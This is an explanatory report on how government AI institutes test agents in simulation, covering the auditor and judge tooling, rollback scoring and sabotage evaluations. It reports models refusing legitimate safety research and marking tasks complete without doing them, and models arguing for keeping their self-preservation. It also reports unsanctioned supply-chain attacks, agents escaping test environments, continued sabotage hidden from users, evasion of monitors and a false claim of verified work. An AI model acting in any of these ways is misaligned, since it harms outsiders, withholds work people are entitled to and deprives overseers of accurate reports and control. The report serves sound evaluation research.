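# How government AI safety institutes test AI agents in simulation, and what the published results can show

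## The institutes and the tests they run

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests advanced AI models, often before their developers release them. In September 2026 it published a finding about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had begun to release that month. AISI had given the model a cybersecurity exercise inside a simulation. *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs the model completed a supply-chain attack, meaning it got malicious code into software that other people rely on. The software and its developers were not part of the exercise, but like everything else in the simulation they were not real, so nobody was harmed.

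AISI ran the test with OpenAI's protective filters switched off, and named as the main limitation that Astra may have behaved differently after spotting signs of a simulation. The result therefore doesn't support a forecast that about three in ten security jobs given to Astra would end in an attack on strangers. Dismissing it would be just as rash, because AISI thought it possible that the model would attempt the same thing outside a simulation, and by September other agents had already broken into real systems during tests. How much a reader can conclude from the result depends on who ran the test, on what terms they had access to the model, and what kind of environment they tested it in.

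### The institutes

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023, the month of the international AI summit at Bletchley Park, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its role is to evaluate what the most capable ("frontier") models can do and to uncover risks before they reach the public. It does not issue licences. Early on, it refused to designate any system "safe" or to take responsibility for a release decision, according to *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, a commentary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee described AISI as an internationally recognised centre of expertise, but not a regulator.

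The American counterpart has had three names. It began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might endanger national security, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. In late September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The body's official NIST page, now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence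 (CAISSI)*, describes its role as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and joint research. Work from before that autumn carries the name CAISI. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, and has no permanent leader, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), which also reported that it had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP, on condition of anonymity, that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

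In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count ten other countries with similar bodies, including France and Japan. The international network of AI safety institutes has also dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In July 2026, AISI reported on the network's meeting in Seoul, where members worked on common practice for evaluations.

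### How they get the models

An institute can test a model before release only if the developer gives it access. Leading developers agreed at Bletchley Park to do this, but within months there was doubt about whether all of them were doing so. In May 2024 the House of Commons' Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access and to publish the developer's reasons.

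By then AISI had begun pre-deployment testing, and in April 2024 it had signed an agreement with its American counterpart to test models jointly and share access to them. The two institutes published the results of their first joint pre-deployment tests late that year, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and on OpenAI's o1 in December. In September 2025 AISI described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as ongoing voluntary collaboration. It expanded its research agreement with Google DeepMind that December and entered a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026.

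Developers often supply a pre-release snapshot, a copy of the model from some point before launch. For instance, AISI tested a snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 in the autumn of 2025. A developer can keep training a model after handing over the copy, so the results strictly apply only to the snapshot, and somebody has to check whether they still hold for the version that customers get. But once an open-weight model is released, anyone can download its files, so an institute can test it without anyone's consent. AISI and CAISI jointly assessed the cyber skills of one such model, Kimi K3, in July 2026.

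For everything else, the institutes depend on companies' goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the public assessment of a model differs from the company's own. Even if an institute reports that a model attacked outsiders in a simulation, the developer still decides whether to release it. Readers can also infer very little about a model from the absence of a published test, because the institute may have found nothing or may never have had access to the model.

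Neither government had changed this by the start of December 2026. In Britain, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reported in October that ministers planned changes to legislation. A month later the Commons committee still listed the lack of statutory powers over model access among ten gaps in the country's safeguards. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could delay or prohibit a model's deployment, with AISI supplying the technical evidence. The government's language was milder. *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a 10 Downing Street statement on the Prime Minister's evidence to MPs on 30 November, says he "asked" the AI companies to be transparent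 and offered them AISI's expertise for independent evaluation.

The American measures are voluntary as well. In August 2026 the White House finalised a framework for testing frontier models but did not publish it, as Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. CAISSI has a role in that framework, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, but the details of that role are not public. In September the White House and leading AI companies followed with a joint commitment, in which the companies promised internal controls, a team to run them, an outside auditor and a supervising board committee. None of these promises concerns access for a government tester, and Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a broadly favourable commentary, criticises the text for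 leaving the government's role open. Congress passed no comprehensive law before the November elections. The new Congress may pass one, but a bill would need 60 votes in the Senate and the president might then veto it, as Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*.

Australia may go further. Its prime minister announced plans for a new AI regulator in November 2026, and the planned rules are expected to include independent evaluation of the most advanced models and a duty to report risks, according to Infostart's *Megalakul az AI-hatóság, de kell a „társadalom támogatása” is az úttörő országban* (2026).

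### What the tests measure

Most of these tests evaluate agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. An agent asked to book a flight to Lisbon opens the airline's site, compares fares, fills in the form and pays, whereas a chatbot asked about flights only returns text. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books the right flight but makes a huge mistake on the way, which a tester who checks only the booking will miss.

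Testers therefore read the steps and the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. In the Astra test, the chain of thought showed that the model sometimes treated an automated reply as permission to attack, in some cases after noting that the reply was probably automated. The model's actions alone could not have shown this.

A model's capability is what it can do when it tries, and its propensity is what it tends to do without being asked. The two need different tests. A capability test gives the model an explicit goal, plenty of time and every chance to succeed. A propensity test has to leave the bad option open without recommending it, because a model that attacks on instruction has shown only that it can follow the instruction. The 29.2% is a propensity figure, but a model also needs a good deal of skill to carry out such an attack, so a low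 figure for a weaker model might reflect either restraint or incompetence.

The filters that AISI had switched off are called cyber classifiers. Developers put them around a model to block harmful cybersecurity requests or actions. With the classifiers on, a test measures how well they work and may not show what the model would have done without them. OpenAI says AISI disabled the classifiers in another test, in July 2026, to measure underlying capability. That is a sound reason, but customers normally get the model with its classifiers on, so a rate from such a test describes the model alone and doesn't show how often the finished product would do the same.

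That is one case of the wider problem of external validity, the degree to which a result found under test conditions holds outside them. Crash tests have the same problem. The American road-safety agency runs cars with dummies inside into walls, and the results are useful to car buyers to the extent that real collisions resemble the test. For AI agents, the largest difference between testing and real use is usually the environment in which the agent acts, and the institutes' tests fall into three groups according to that environment.

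### Three settings

In some tests, a second AI model, the auditor model, plays the user and makes up the result of every tool the agent uses. If the agent types a command to list the files in a folder, the auditor model invents a plausible list. If the agent then opens one of the files, the auditor model invents the contents too. The agent cannot damage anything, and the testers can stage situations that would be hard to arrange in real life, such as an employer covering up a fraud. But keeping the details consistent is difficult. Over a long run, the auditor model may give a file two different dates or get a colleague's name wrong, and an agent that notices such errors may act as though the situation were fictional.

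Other tests use a closed network with real operating systems and software, often on virtual machines, but no outside connection. Security trainers call such a network a cyber range. AISI's hardest, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). An agent starts on one machine without login credentials and has to gain administrative control of the research systems. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI ran all of these evaluations with the internet off. The software itself rejects a wrong password, so no second model has to predict what would have happened. However, real software can also have faults, such as a misconfigured router that gave the agents unintended access to protected internal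 services from the start.

A range uses genuine machines but lacks the organisation that would normally surround them. Zero Energy, for example, had no real users and no security staff on watch. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber-defence authority, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. A range can therefore overstate the danger in one respect and understate it in another, so there is no simple way to convert its success rate into a rate for real companies.

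The remaining setting is a network with live internet access. AISI used it in July 2026, in the test for which it had disabled the classifiers. According to OpenAI, AISI left the internet on so that the agents could download tools and work in conditions closer to those of a human attacker. The agents were authorised to attack only a simulated network, but nobody had told them explicitly how they could and could not use the open internet. AISI later found that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Because the targets were real, whatever the agents believed about their surroundings, the episode is a kind of evidence that no simulation can provide. For the same reason, no institute can responsibly repeat such a test a few hundred times to measure how often agents act this way.

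Test environments are not always as isolated as testers intend. In July 2026, agents broke out of one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations because a misconfiguration had left a supposedly separate test environment connected to the internet. Help Net Security describes both cases. Agents can also learn about their setting from inside a closed environment. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent confined to a sealed-off part of its research platform had identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was. Interpreting any published rate therefore requires knowing what the agent could access and what it could learn about its environment.

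## How a simulated test is built and scored

AISI runs its fully simulated tests with its own version of Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. Without such a tool, a researcher who wants to know whether a model will hide a mistake from its employer has to create the office, the files and the mistake, then run the model and read the transcripts. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) argues that this takes so much engineering that researchers can test only a few behaviours by hand. The tool therefore uses other models to do most of the work.

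Anthropic built Petri on Inspect, AISI's framework for running evaluations, and AISI used Petri before its public release. Anthropic later handed the project to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that develops evaluation software, so that the rest of the industry would regard the results as neutral.

Each run involves an auditor model, the target model being tested, and a judge model that scores the transcript afterwards.

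### From seed to transcript

A run starts from a seed, a written description of the scenario that the auditor reads and the target never sees. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* uses a one-paragraph seed that tells the auditor to play someone near the start of a manic episode and seek the target's support for reckless plans. AISI's seeds are far more detailed. When a seed is vague, the auditor has to fill in the gaps, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that the auditor often did so in unrealistic ways.

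AISI has produced its seeds in two ways. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) describes one of them. The target worked as a research assistant inside an AI company, and each scenario was assembled from four interchangeable parts: the purpose of the research, the task, whether the research would alter the target itself or another model, and whether the target worked alone or with a user.

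In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) had a model write 100 scenarios. They told it how to write for Petri, what tools and infrastructure a cybersecurity exercise would plausibly contain, and which situations were likely to bring out the behaviour they were looking for. They also selected the ten scenarios in which Astra had most often gone out of scope during early testing, and several of their findings come from those ten alone.

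Once it has a seed, the auditor writes the target's system message (the standing instructions a model reads first), declares the tools and sends the first request. The tools are only names and descriptions. In the Astra test, for example, the target had one tool for submitting its answer and another for running commands on a Linux machine that did not exist.

The target then replies or uses a tool, the auditor writes the next message or the tool's result, and the target continues from there. The Astra test had no simulated user, so whenever the target asked a question, it received the same automated message telling it to proceed on its own judgement. Inspect's standard agent software sends that message by default.

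The run ends when the auditor closes it or reaches a turn limit. The default limit is 30, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, but AISI allowed 200 turns in the Astra test. The limit applies to the auditor's turns, and the auditor uses some of them for repairs that the target never sees. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of test on eight models. In runs that reached the limit, Astra got a median of 146 turns and Anthropic's Mythos 5 got 196. Models with the same limit therefore had different numbers of turns in which to misbehave, and some runs stopped while an attack was still in progress.

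### Rollback and the three rates

The auditor can also return the conversation to an earlier point, which Petri's developers call rollback. This erases everything after that point from the target's memory but not the auditor's, so the auditor can try several approaches on a target in exactly the same state. In Meridian Labs' example, the user says he has been awake for two days and wants to empty his savings and drive to Nevada. If the target urges him to talk to someone he trusts, the auditor can go back, leave out the savings, and ask for help with a spontaneous road trip. The second answer helps show how robust the target's caution was.

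In AISI's case study, the auditor often rolled back after the target refused or mentioned that it might be in a test. In the Astra test, it did so occasionally, for instance when the target had caught it in a mistake. If a target in the case study was working alone and declined the task, the rules required the auditor to send at least five notices asking the target to continue before rolling back. Some targets reconsidered whether the task was harmful and agreed to do it after two or three notices.

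Rollback lets one run contain several branches with different outcomes. Suppose a seed makes the target a bookkeeping assistant for a bakery chain, and the testers want to know whether it will falsify an invoice to hide its own mistake.

In the first branch, the target refuses to open the accounts without a manager's approval, so the auditor goes back and supplies the approval. In the second, the target falsifies the invoice, but then remarks that the invoice is dated 31 June, a day that doesn't exist. The auditor goes back again and corrects the date. In the third, the target reports its mistake to the manager and the run ends. One branch of the three was bad, and there are three ways to report that:

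| Measure | What it counts | Result for this run |
|---|---|---|
| Last branch | The outcome of the third branch only | 0% |
| Any branch | Whether at least one branch was bad | 100% |
| Average over branches | The bad share of all branches | 33% |

If the auditor had got the date right the first time, it would have had no reason to go back after the second branch. The run would have ended with a falsified invoice, and the scores would have been 100% for the last branch, 100% for any branch and 50% for the average. A trivial mistake in the simulation can therefore reverse the last-branch result.

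The measures suit different questions. For suspected sabotage, Souly and colleagues counted a run if the judge flagged any branch, which makes sense when even one instance would be serious. To find out whether their simulation could be made convincing, they used the last branch, after the auditor had had chances to correct its mistakes. They cautioned that the auditor may have stopped there only because it failed to notice the target's suspicion.

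The any-branch rate also rises with the number of branches. If a target misbehaves in 5% of branches, and the branches are independent, a run with five branches has a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of including at least one with misbehavior. Two tests of the same model can therefore produce very different any-branch rates just because one auditor rolled back more often.

### Imitating a real coding assistant

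The original Petri left the auditor to invent the target's whole workplace, and the unconvincing details it often produced gave the target reasons to treat the situation as fiction. AISI's team saw suspiciously convenient tools, obviously fake results and users who did not act like users. Anthropic had similar trouble during development, when early auditors created tools with names like "process_financial_data" and no hint of how they might work. Anthropic also compared the simulated users' messages with real human chats and found that the simulated messages used the word "curious" 233 times as often and contained nearly six times as many questions each.

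For the case study, AISI rebuilt the testing tool to imitate Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. The team routed Claude Code's traffic through a proxy, a program that relays messages between software and a server. By inspecting the requests, they reconstructed Claude Code's tools, the pattern of its requests and how it manages long conversations. The target received a detailed system message and a fixed set of tools, as though it were an in-house version of Claude Code at Anthropic. The auditor still wrote the tool results and any user messages, but no longer had to invent the tools.

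To check how realistic the simulation was, the team took records of their own staff using Claude Code, ran similar tasks through the simulation, and asked models which transcript in each pair came from a test. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models could still identify the sabotage scenarios as tests, largely because the stakes were unusually high, and better tools would not change that.

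Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, took a related approach and gave the auditor a library of real system messages, tool definitions and code. In coding tests where the target could cheat, a judge model mistook the simulated transcript for the real one in 4.6% of comparisons without the library and 32.8% with it. The library helped much less in a scenario where the target learned it would be shut down. An optional add-on in the latest version of Petri goes further by running the target inside the actual software customers use.

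### Starting in the middle of a long task

An agent's working memory is limited, so on a long job the software around it periodically replaces the full record with a summary, called the compaction message, and the agent continues from that. AISI uses this feature to start a simulated run late in a task. The first input the target receives includes a summary of work it has supposedly already done.

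One of the published examples from the Astra test describes an agent that has spent more than 19 hours trying to read a file on a fictional firmware server. It lists the machines on the network, the scripts still running and about twenty failed approaches. The auditor only has to simulate what happens next, so AISI can see what a model does once the obvious routes have failed, without running the agent for 19 hours or keeping a simulation consistent for that long.

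Because the testers write the summary, they control what the target knows. Järviniemi and colleagues used this to investigate the July 2026 incident, in which Mythos 5 had attacked real people while describing them as simulated. They took the summary from just before a key step and added between 0 and 16 clarifications indicating that these people were real and had nothing to do with the exercise. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, or 225 times in total, with simulated tools and no internet. They kept the rest of the starting position the same so that they could attribute a change in behaviour to the added information.

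They first had to correct the original summary, which used words like "persona" and "sim" for real people and surroundings. An agent that works from such a summary inherits its errors, as does a test that copies the summary without checking it.

Another weakness of the method is that the target never did the work in the summary, and a long list of failures might push it towards drastic measures. In the Astra test, the suggested next steps did not mention a supply-chain attack. Souly and colleagues also tested Astra on a separate set of scenarios without compaction messages, and it still took unsanctioned actions, so the behaviour doesn't depend entirely on compaction. How much compaction adds is unknown, because the two sets also differed in other ways. The researchers had selected the second set for high rates of out-of-scope behaviour in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and had not applied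 all of their later realism improvements to it.

### Repairing the simulation

Language models are poor substitutes for computers when exact results matter. For example, a file's hash is a string of characters that a program calculates from the file's contents, and anyone who recalculates it from the same file should get the same string. An auditor that makes up a plausible-looking hash can't guarantee that it will match, and an agent doing security work may well check. Anthropic warned in 2025 that auditors might struggle with complex software and large calculations, and suggested giving them tools that could run code.

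Early versions of the Astra test, including those behind the results in the model's system card, had a problem with the target recognising the simulation. To fix this for its September 2026 report, AISI gave the auditor simple helper tools for things it had been getting wrong, such as hashes. AISI also changed the auditor's instructions so that it would more often notice when the target pointed out an inaccuracy, and generate the tool result again. Finally, AISI warned the auditor about its common mistakes and gave it more turns to go back and correct them.

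Regenerating results may not remove every error, because the auditor learns of errors from what the target writes and can miss one that the target has noticed but not mentioned. The target then continues with evidence that its environment is simulated, and nothing in the transcript shows the reader that it noticed.

In Petri 2.0, a separate model reads each of the auditor's actions and sends implausible ones back for rewriting before the target sees them. Together with more carefully written seeds, this led to a median drop of 47.3% in Claude models' recognition that they were in a test. But several models also became less likely to take drastic steps on their own initiative. After reading the transcripts, Anthropic thought the likely explanation was that the planted temptations now came later and among so much ordinary material that some targets missed or ignored them. So when a model behaves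 better in a more realistic test, evaluators have to check that it noticed the opportunity to behave badly.

### The judge and the human reviewers

Petri's standard judge receives a transcript with numbered messages. It scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions, such as deception or flattery, and cites messages to justify each score. It also rates the auditor's work, including whether the scenario was valid and plausible. Meridian Labs advises users to check those ratings before trusting the target's scores.

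Petri's average scores are useful mainly for comparing models. They depend on how many seeds tempt the target into the behaviour being scored, so adding a hundred harmless seeds would lower the average even if the model stayed the same. AISI instead mainly reports the percentage of runs in which something specific happened, and gives its judges instructions written for that purpose. In the case study, the judge had notes for each scenario on what good work, poor work and sabotage would look like.

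To validate a judge, researchers read transcripts themselves, compare their conclusions with the judge's and revise its instructions where the two differ. AISI did this for the Astra test. The judge flagged a small share of runs as sabotage, but people reviewed a subset of these and found that all of them were false alarms. In most, the target had done something less than ideal and given a reasonable justification for it. The researchers' best guess was that the target had occasionally misunderstood the scenario.

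Without the human review, AISI would have reported sabotage that its own staff could not find. But reading flagged transcripts only catches false alarms, so people also have to read transcripts the judge did not flag to find sabotage it missed. AISI's researchers acknowledged that they had little to tune the judge against because they had no confirmed case of sabotage. The case study's finding of no sabotage is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if AISI had shown that the judge could recognise real sabotage.

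In the Astra test, AISI's automated judges sometimes missed passages in which the model identified its environment as simulated, because the model's reasoning differed so much from that of earlier models. The researchers then had each message and block of reasoning assessed separately, rather than relying on a reading of the whole transcript.

The choice of judge also affects the result. Anthropic tried five models as judges and found that GPT-5 tended to rate OpenAI's models as less misaligned than the other judges did. When the same judge scored the same transcripts twice, the correlation between its scores was typically between 0.75 and 0.85, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Järviniemi and colleagues used Anthropic's Opus 5 as the auditor and to classify the results, and it was also one of the eight models they tested. Using one model throughout keeps conditions similar for every target,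 but any blind spot or bias it has will affect the whole comparison.

### What the design buys and what it costs

Because the victims are invented, the testers can safely let an attack continue and see how far the target will go. Simulation also makes large numbers of runs practical. AISI plans 100 scenarios with five runs each, or 500 runs per model, which is enough to observe behaviour that a few hand-built tests might miss.

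Simulation also lets testers change one factor at a time. In the case study, they removed the threat that the research would alter the target and left the rest of the scenario intact. Overall refusal rates hardly changed, which suggests that the threat was not the main reason for refusing. In the Astra test, they added one sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, and attacks became much rarer.

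However, the details the auditor invents can affect how often attacks get through, as well as how realistic the test is. Many of Astra's attempted attacks stalled when it could not solve a simulated CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated visitors. The auditor had made up the puzzle and decided whether each answer was right. A more lenient auditor would probably have let more attacks through. Nobody has compared the difficulty of the simulated puzzles with that of real ones.

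The auditor can also steer the target. Anthropic describes tests of whether a model would report wrongdoing unprompted, in which the auditor asked whether any authorities should be told. A target that then contacted the authorities might have been following the hint.

In AISI's case study, the auditor's instructions gave it the ultimate goal of getting the target to secretly sabotage the task. This sometimes distorted even ordinary assignments. For example, the auditor turned a project to improve a model's mathematics into one that taught the model to solve students' homework instead of giving them teaching advice, and some targets refused to help. When the researchers removed this pressure from the ordinary scenarios, refusals fell for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but rose slightly for the snapshot of Opus 4.5. Because the effect differed between models, no standard correction would remove it.

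For the Astra test, AISI used judge models and its own reading of transcripts to check whether the prompts had encouraged the attacks, and concluded that they had not. That check covers steering within a run, but the researchers had also asked for scenarios likely to elicit the behaviour. The 29.2% is therefore a rate for difficult exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and the internet seemed to be available, conditions that may be rare in ordinary security work.

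## Simulated research work and the question of sabotage

AISI built its imitation of Claude Code to test whether a model would secretly sabotage safety research. AI companies use their own models as research assistants, including on some research meant to make future models safe. If a model sabotaged that research, the company might train its next model on bad data or rely on a faulty safety check, and it might not find out for a long time.

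Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic already uses Claude models to generate training data, write research code, monitor other agents and assess the alignment of newly trained models, or how reliably they pursue the goals their developers intend. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, which gave the first results of the sabotage tests in November 2025, mentions weakened guardrails, subtle bugs in oversight systems and poisoned training data as possible forms of sabotage. A model might sabotage research because it has learned to protect its own capabilities, or those of its successors, even against its developer's wishes.

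Sabotage of this kind is hard to recognise because honest research often goes wrong too. A useless dataset may result from sabotage, carelessness or a misread instruction, and the files may look the same in each case. Testers therefore have to work out what the model was trying to do as well as judge the quality of its work.

### The case study

The November results covered only Claude models (Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5). The full case study, dated April 2026, added OpenAI's GPT-5. In every scenario the target had to improve, change or monitor the behaviour of an AI model. By doing the job badly, the target could leave that model unchanged or bring it closer to the target's own values.

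Souly and colleagues varied the four parts of each scenario: the motivation for the research, the activity, the replacement threat and the target's autonomy. The safety-relevant motivations included making models less likely to report innocent people to the authorities, weakening their self-preservation, and changing their values or their views on particular issues. The team chose these to provoke unusual behaviour, after seeing how Sonnet 4.5 and an earlier version of Opus 4.5 responded to such topics. For comparison, they used ordinary motivations, such as improving a model's mathematics or fixing its tool-use errors.

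The target's activity might be writing artificial examples for training a model, summarising experiments that compared differently trained versions, or choosing the monitors that would flag suspicious behaviour in real use.

In scenarios with a replacement threat, the model to be changed had the same name as the target. In the other scenarios, the target was told it was working on an "experimental candidate model". The researchers point out that a target might still expect the new model to replace it, so this wording may have reduced the threat without removing it.

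A target that worked alone, without a simulated user, had a tool for reporting that it had finished.

A target working alone might have to write training examples that will weaken its own self-preservation. It could sabotage the task by writing several hundred examples that look relevant but teach nothing, then reporting that the job is done. It could instead object openly and not write the examples.

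The researchers found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. The judge flagged few cases, and the ones the researchers reviewed were false alarms. This result is weaker evidence about GPT-5 than about the Claude models, because the team could read the Claude models' full chain of thought but not GPT-5's, and GPT-5 also tended to write less when it used tools. Reviewers therefore had less information for telling whether a flaw in GPT-5's work was deliberate or an honest mistake.

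### Open refusals

Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 snapshot often refused to do the work. Opus 4.1 refused much less often, and GPT-5 did not show the same pattern. The motivation for the research made the most difference, with Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 snapshot refusing safety-relevant research far more often than ordinary research.

The models sometimes objected to the aim of the research. They argued, for example, that self-preservation was valid in certain circumstances and worth keeping, or that a model should be able to report wrongdoing when it thought this appropriate. When the research would alter the target itself, they sometimes said that an AI system shouldn't take part in its own training and that people should approve and oversee the process. They also objected to tasks that seemed too broad, especially those involving direct changes to training data or to models already in use.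 In some of these cases they offered recommendations and left the changes to Anthropic's staff.

The Opus 4.5 snapshot refused somewhat less when it could reason before answering. In its reasoning, it sometimes began to refuse, then concluded that it was overthinking the wider implications and should just do the task. The researchers didn't see this pattern in Sonnet 4.5, and reasoning made little difference to how often that model refused.

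When the two models worked alone, they often used the tool for reporting completion without attempting the task. An employer who looked only at that signal would have thought the work was finished. Such a refusal is open only if somebody reads the model's explanation, or at least checks whether any work accompanies the report.

AISI's researchers also encountered refusals in their own work, which is some evidence that the refusals were not just a product of the simulation. One researcher asked Sonnet 4.5 to help format text containing the case study's scenario descriptions. The model declined, saying it didn't want to assist with research involving deception or the measurement of harmful capabilities. Another researcher was using Claude Code on a project to edit transcripts so that models under test would report being in real use. Sonnet 4.5 objected to tricking models about their situation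 and agreed to help only after the researcher wrote a list of questions and answers explaining why the research mattered. The Opus 4.5 snapshot still refused after reading the list. Souly and colleagues describe these incidents as rare and anecdotal, so they can't confirm the refusal rates measured in the simulation.

Open refusal is much less dangerous than sabotage, because the researcher knows that the work hasn't been done and can give it to someone else. The refusals are also slight evidence against sabotage. Disagreeing with the research would give the models a motive to sabotage it, but they stated their disagreement openly.

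However, a conversation that ends in refusal doesn't show how the target would have done the work. Frequent refusals leave fewer completed tasks in which sabotage could have appeared, so counting every run overstates the evidence behind the finding of no sabotage.

### A larger set of scenarios

UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, published on 27 April 2026, largely removed that weakness for two newer models. The institute tested pre-release snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, along with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, on 297 scenarios in which the target worked alone. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused, so nearly all of their runs could show how they did the research.

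No model started sabotaging the research unprompted. The judge again flagged a few runs, but AISI's staff reviewed them and concluded that the judge was mistaken.

AISI counts the fall in refusals as an improvement, and it clearly is one for a company that needs the research done. The cause is less clear, because AISI had revised and expanded the scenarios since the case study, and some of the difference may come from those changes. The lower refusal rate also doesn't show whether the newer models have no objection to the research or just don't mention one. A hidden objection would be worrying if the quality of their work had suffered, but AISI found no sign of that.

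### Sabotage already under way

The April evaluation added a test that AISI calls a sabotage continuation evaluation. A separate model generates a realistic record of an agent sabotaging a research task, including the agent's reasoning. AISI then cuts the record off partway through and gives it to the target as the history of the task. The target has to continue from there, much as it would from a compaction message.

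In the training-data example, the history might show an agent deciding to keep its self-preservation and then writing forty useless examples. The target could point out the problem and replace the examples, or write sixty more like them. AISI measures how often a target actively continues the sabotage.

| Model | Started sabotage unprompted | Actively continued sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Never | 7% |
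| Sonnet 4.6 | Never | 4% |
| Opus 4.6 | Never | 3% |
| Opus 4.7 | Never | 0% |

Every run in the continuation test begins with sabotage that someone else has already started, so the 7% for Mythos Preview applies only to such tasks. It does not measure how often Mythos Preview sabotages research tasks in general.

Suppose a company gives Mythos Preview 10,000 research tasks that another model left half-finished, and that model had sabotaged ten of them. If the 7% rate held in real use, Mythos Preview would continue the sabotage in an average of 0.7 tasks out of the 10,000.

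The same percentage wouldn't apply to sabotage that Mythos Preview had started itself. A model with its own reasons for sabotaging a task would probably be more likely to continue than one that was given a task already sabotaged. The continuation test can't measure this difference, because the target didn't choose to start the sabotage.

Mythos Preview did not necessarily expose the sabotage in the other 93% of cases. If a model does the next part of the job properly but never mentions the bad data, it leaves the research unprotected, even though it hasn't actively continued the sabotage.

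UK AISI describes the continuation results as less direct evidence than those of the unprompted test, since models may never encounter such histories in real use. It gives two reasons for running the continuation test anyway. First, where several models share research work, one may well take over a task from another, and ideally it would notice and correct any sabotage. Second, a model that continues sabotage might also be more likely to start it in some situation that the unprompted scenarios don't cover, although AISI says the nature of this connection remains unclear.

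Opus 4.7 never continued the sabotage. If the histories were so leading that any model would follow them, it should have done so at least occasionally. The differences between models therefore seem to reflect the models as well as the design of the test, though a difference as small as that between 3% and 4% could easily be chance.

AISI also compared what the models wrote in their chain of thought with what they told the user, in cases where the history contained reasoning about sabotage and the model continued the sabotage. Mythos Preview reasoned about sabotage but presented its work as harmless in 65% of these cases, compared with between 5% and 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

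AISI doesn't know the cause. Mythos Preview may have been imitating concealment in the history, but then one might expect the other two models to have imitated it about as often. The 65% is a share of a small group of runs, so it doesn't show that Mythos Preview usually deceives its users. But a supervisor who read only the model's reports would have missed most of the sabotage in that group.

### Newer models

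UK AISI has published less about how later models behave in research work. Its Red Team, which ran these tests, posted nothing about research sabotage between the April evaluation and 23 November 2026. Its posts in that period covered cheating in evaluations, the monitors that AI companies use and Astra's supply-chain attacks.

The news site Forkast reports that in 76% of the cases where OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol actively continued sabotage, it reasoned about the sabotage without disclosing it. The figure appears to come from AISI's continuation test. It is similar to the 65% for Mythos Preview, but without knowing how often Sol continued sabotage, readers can't work out how often concealed sabotage occurred. Forkast also reports that AISI observed that Sol seemed to anticipate how people might monitor it and took more sophisticated steps than GPT-5.5 to avoid the checks.

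There is also evidence from real work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Sol edited an internal research draft to say an equation had been computed and verified, although it knew this was false. When challenged, Sol found that the script had been given the expected answer and had never calculated anything.

OpenAI grades model misbehaviour during internal use on a scale from 0 to 4, and reserves 4 for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. It says it has not seen Sol take any such action. It believes misaligned behaviour in coding work generally comes from models being too eager to finish the task and treating anything not explicitly forbidden as allowed.

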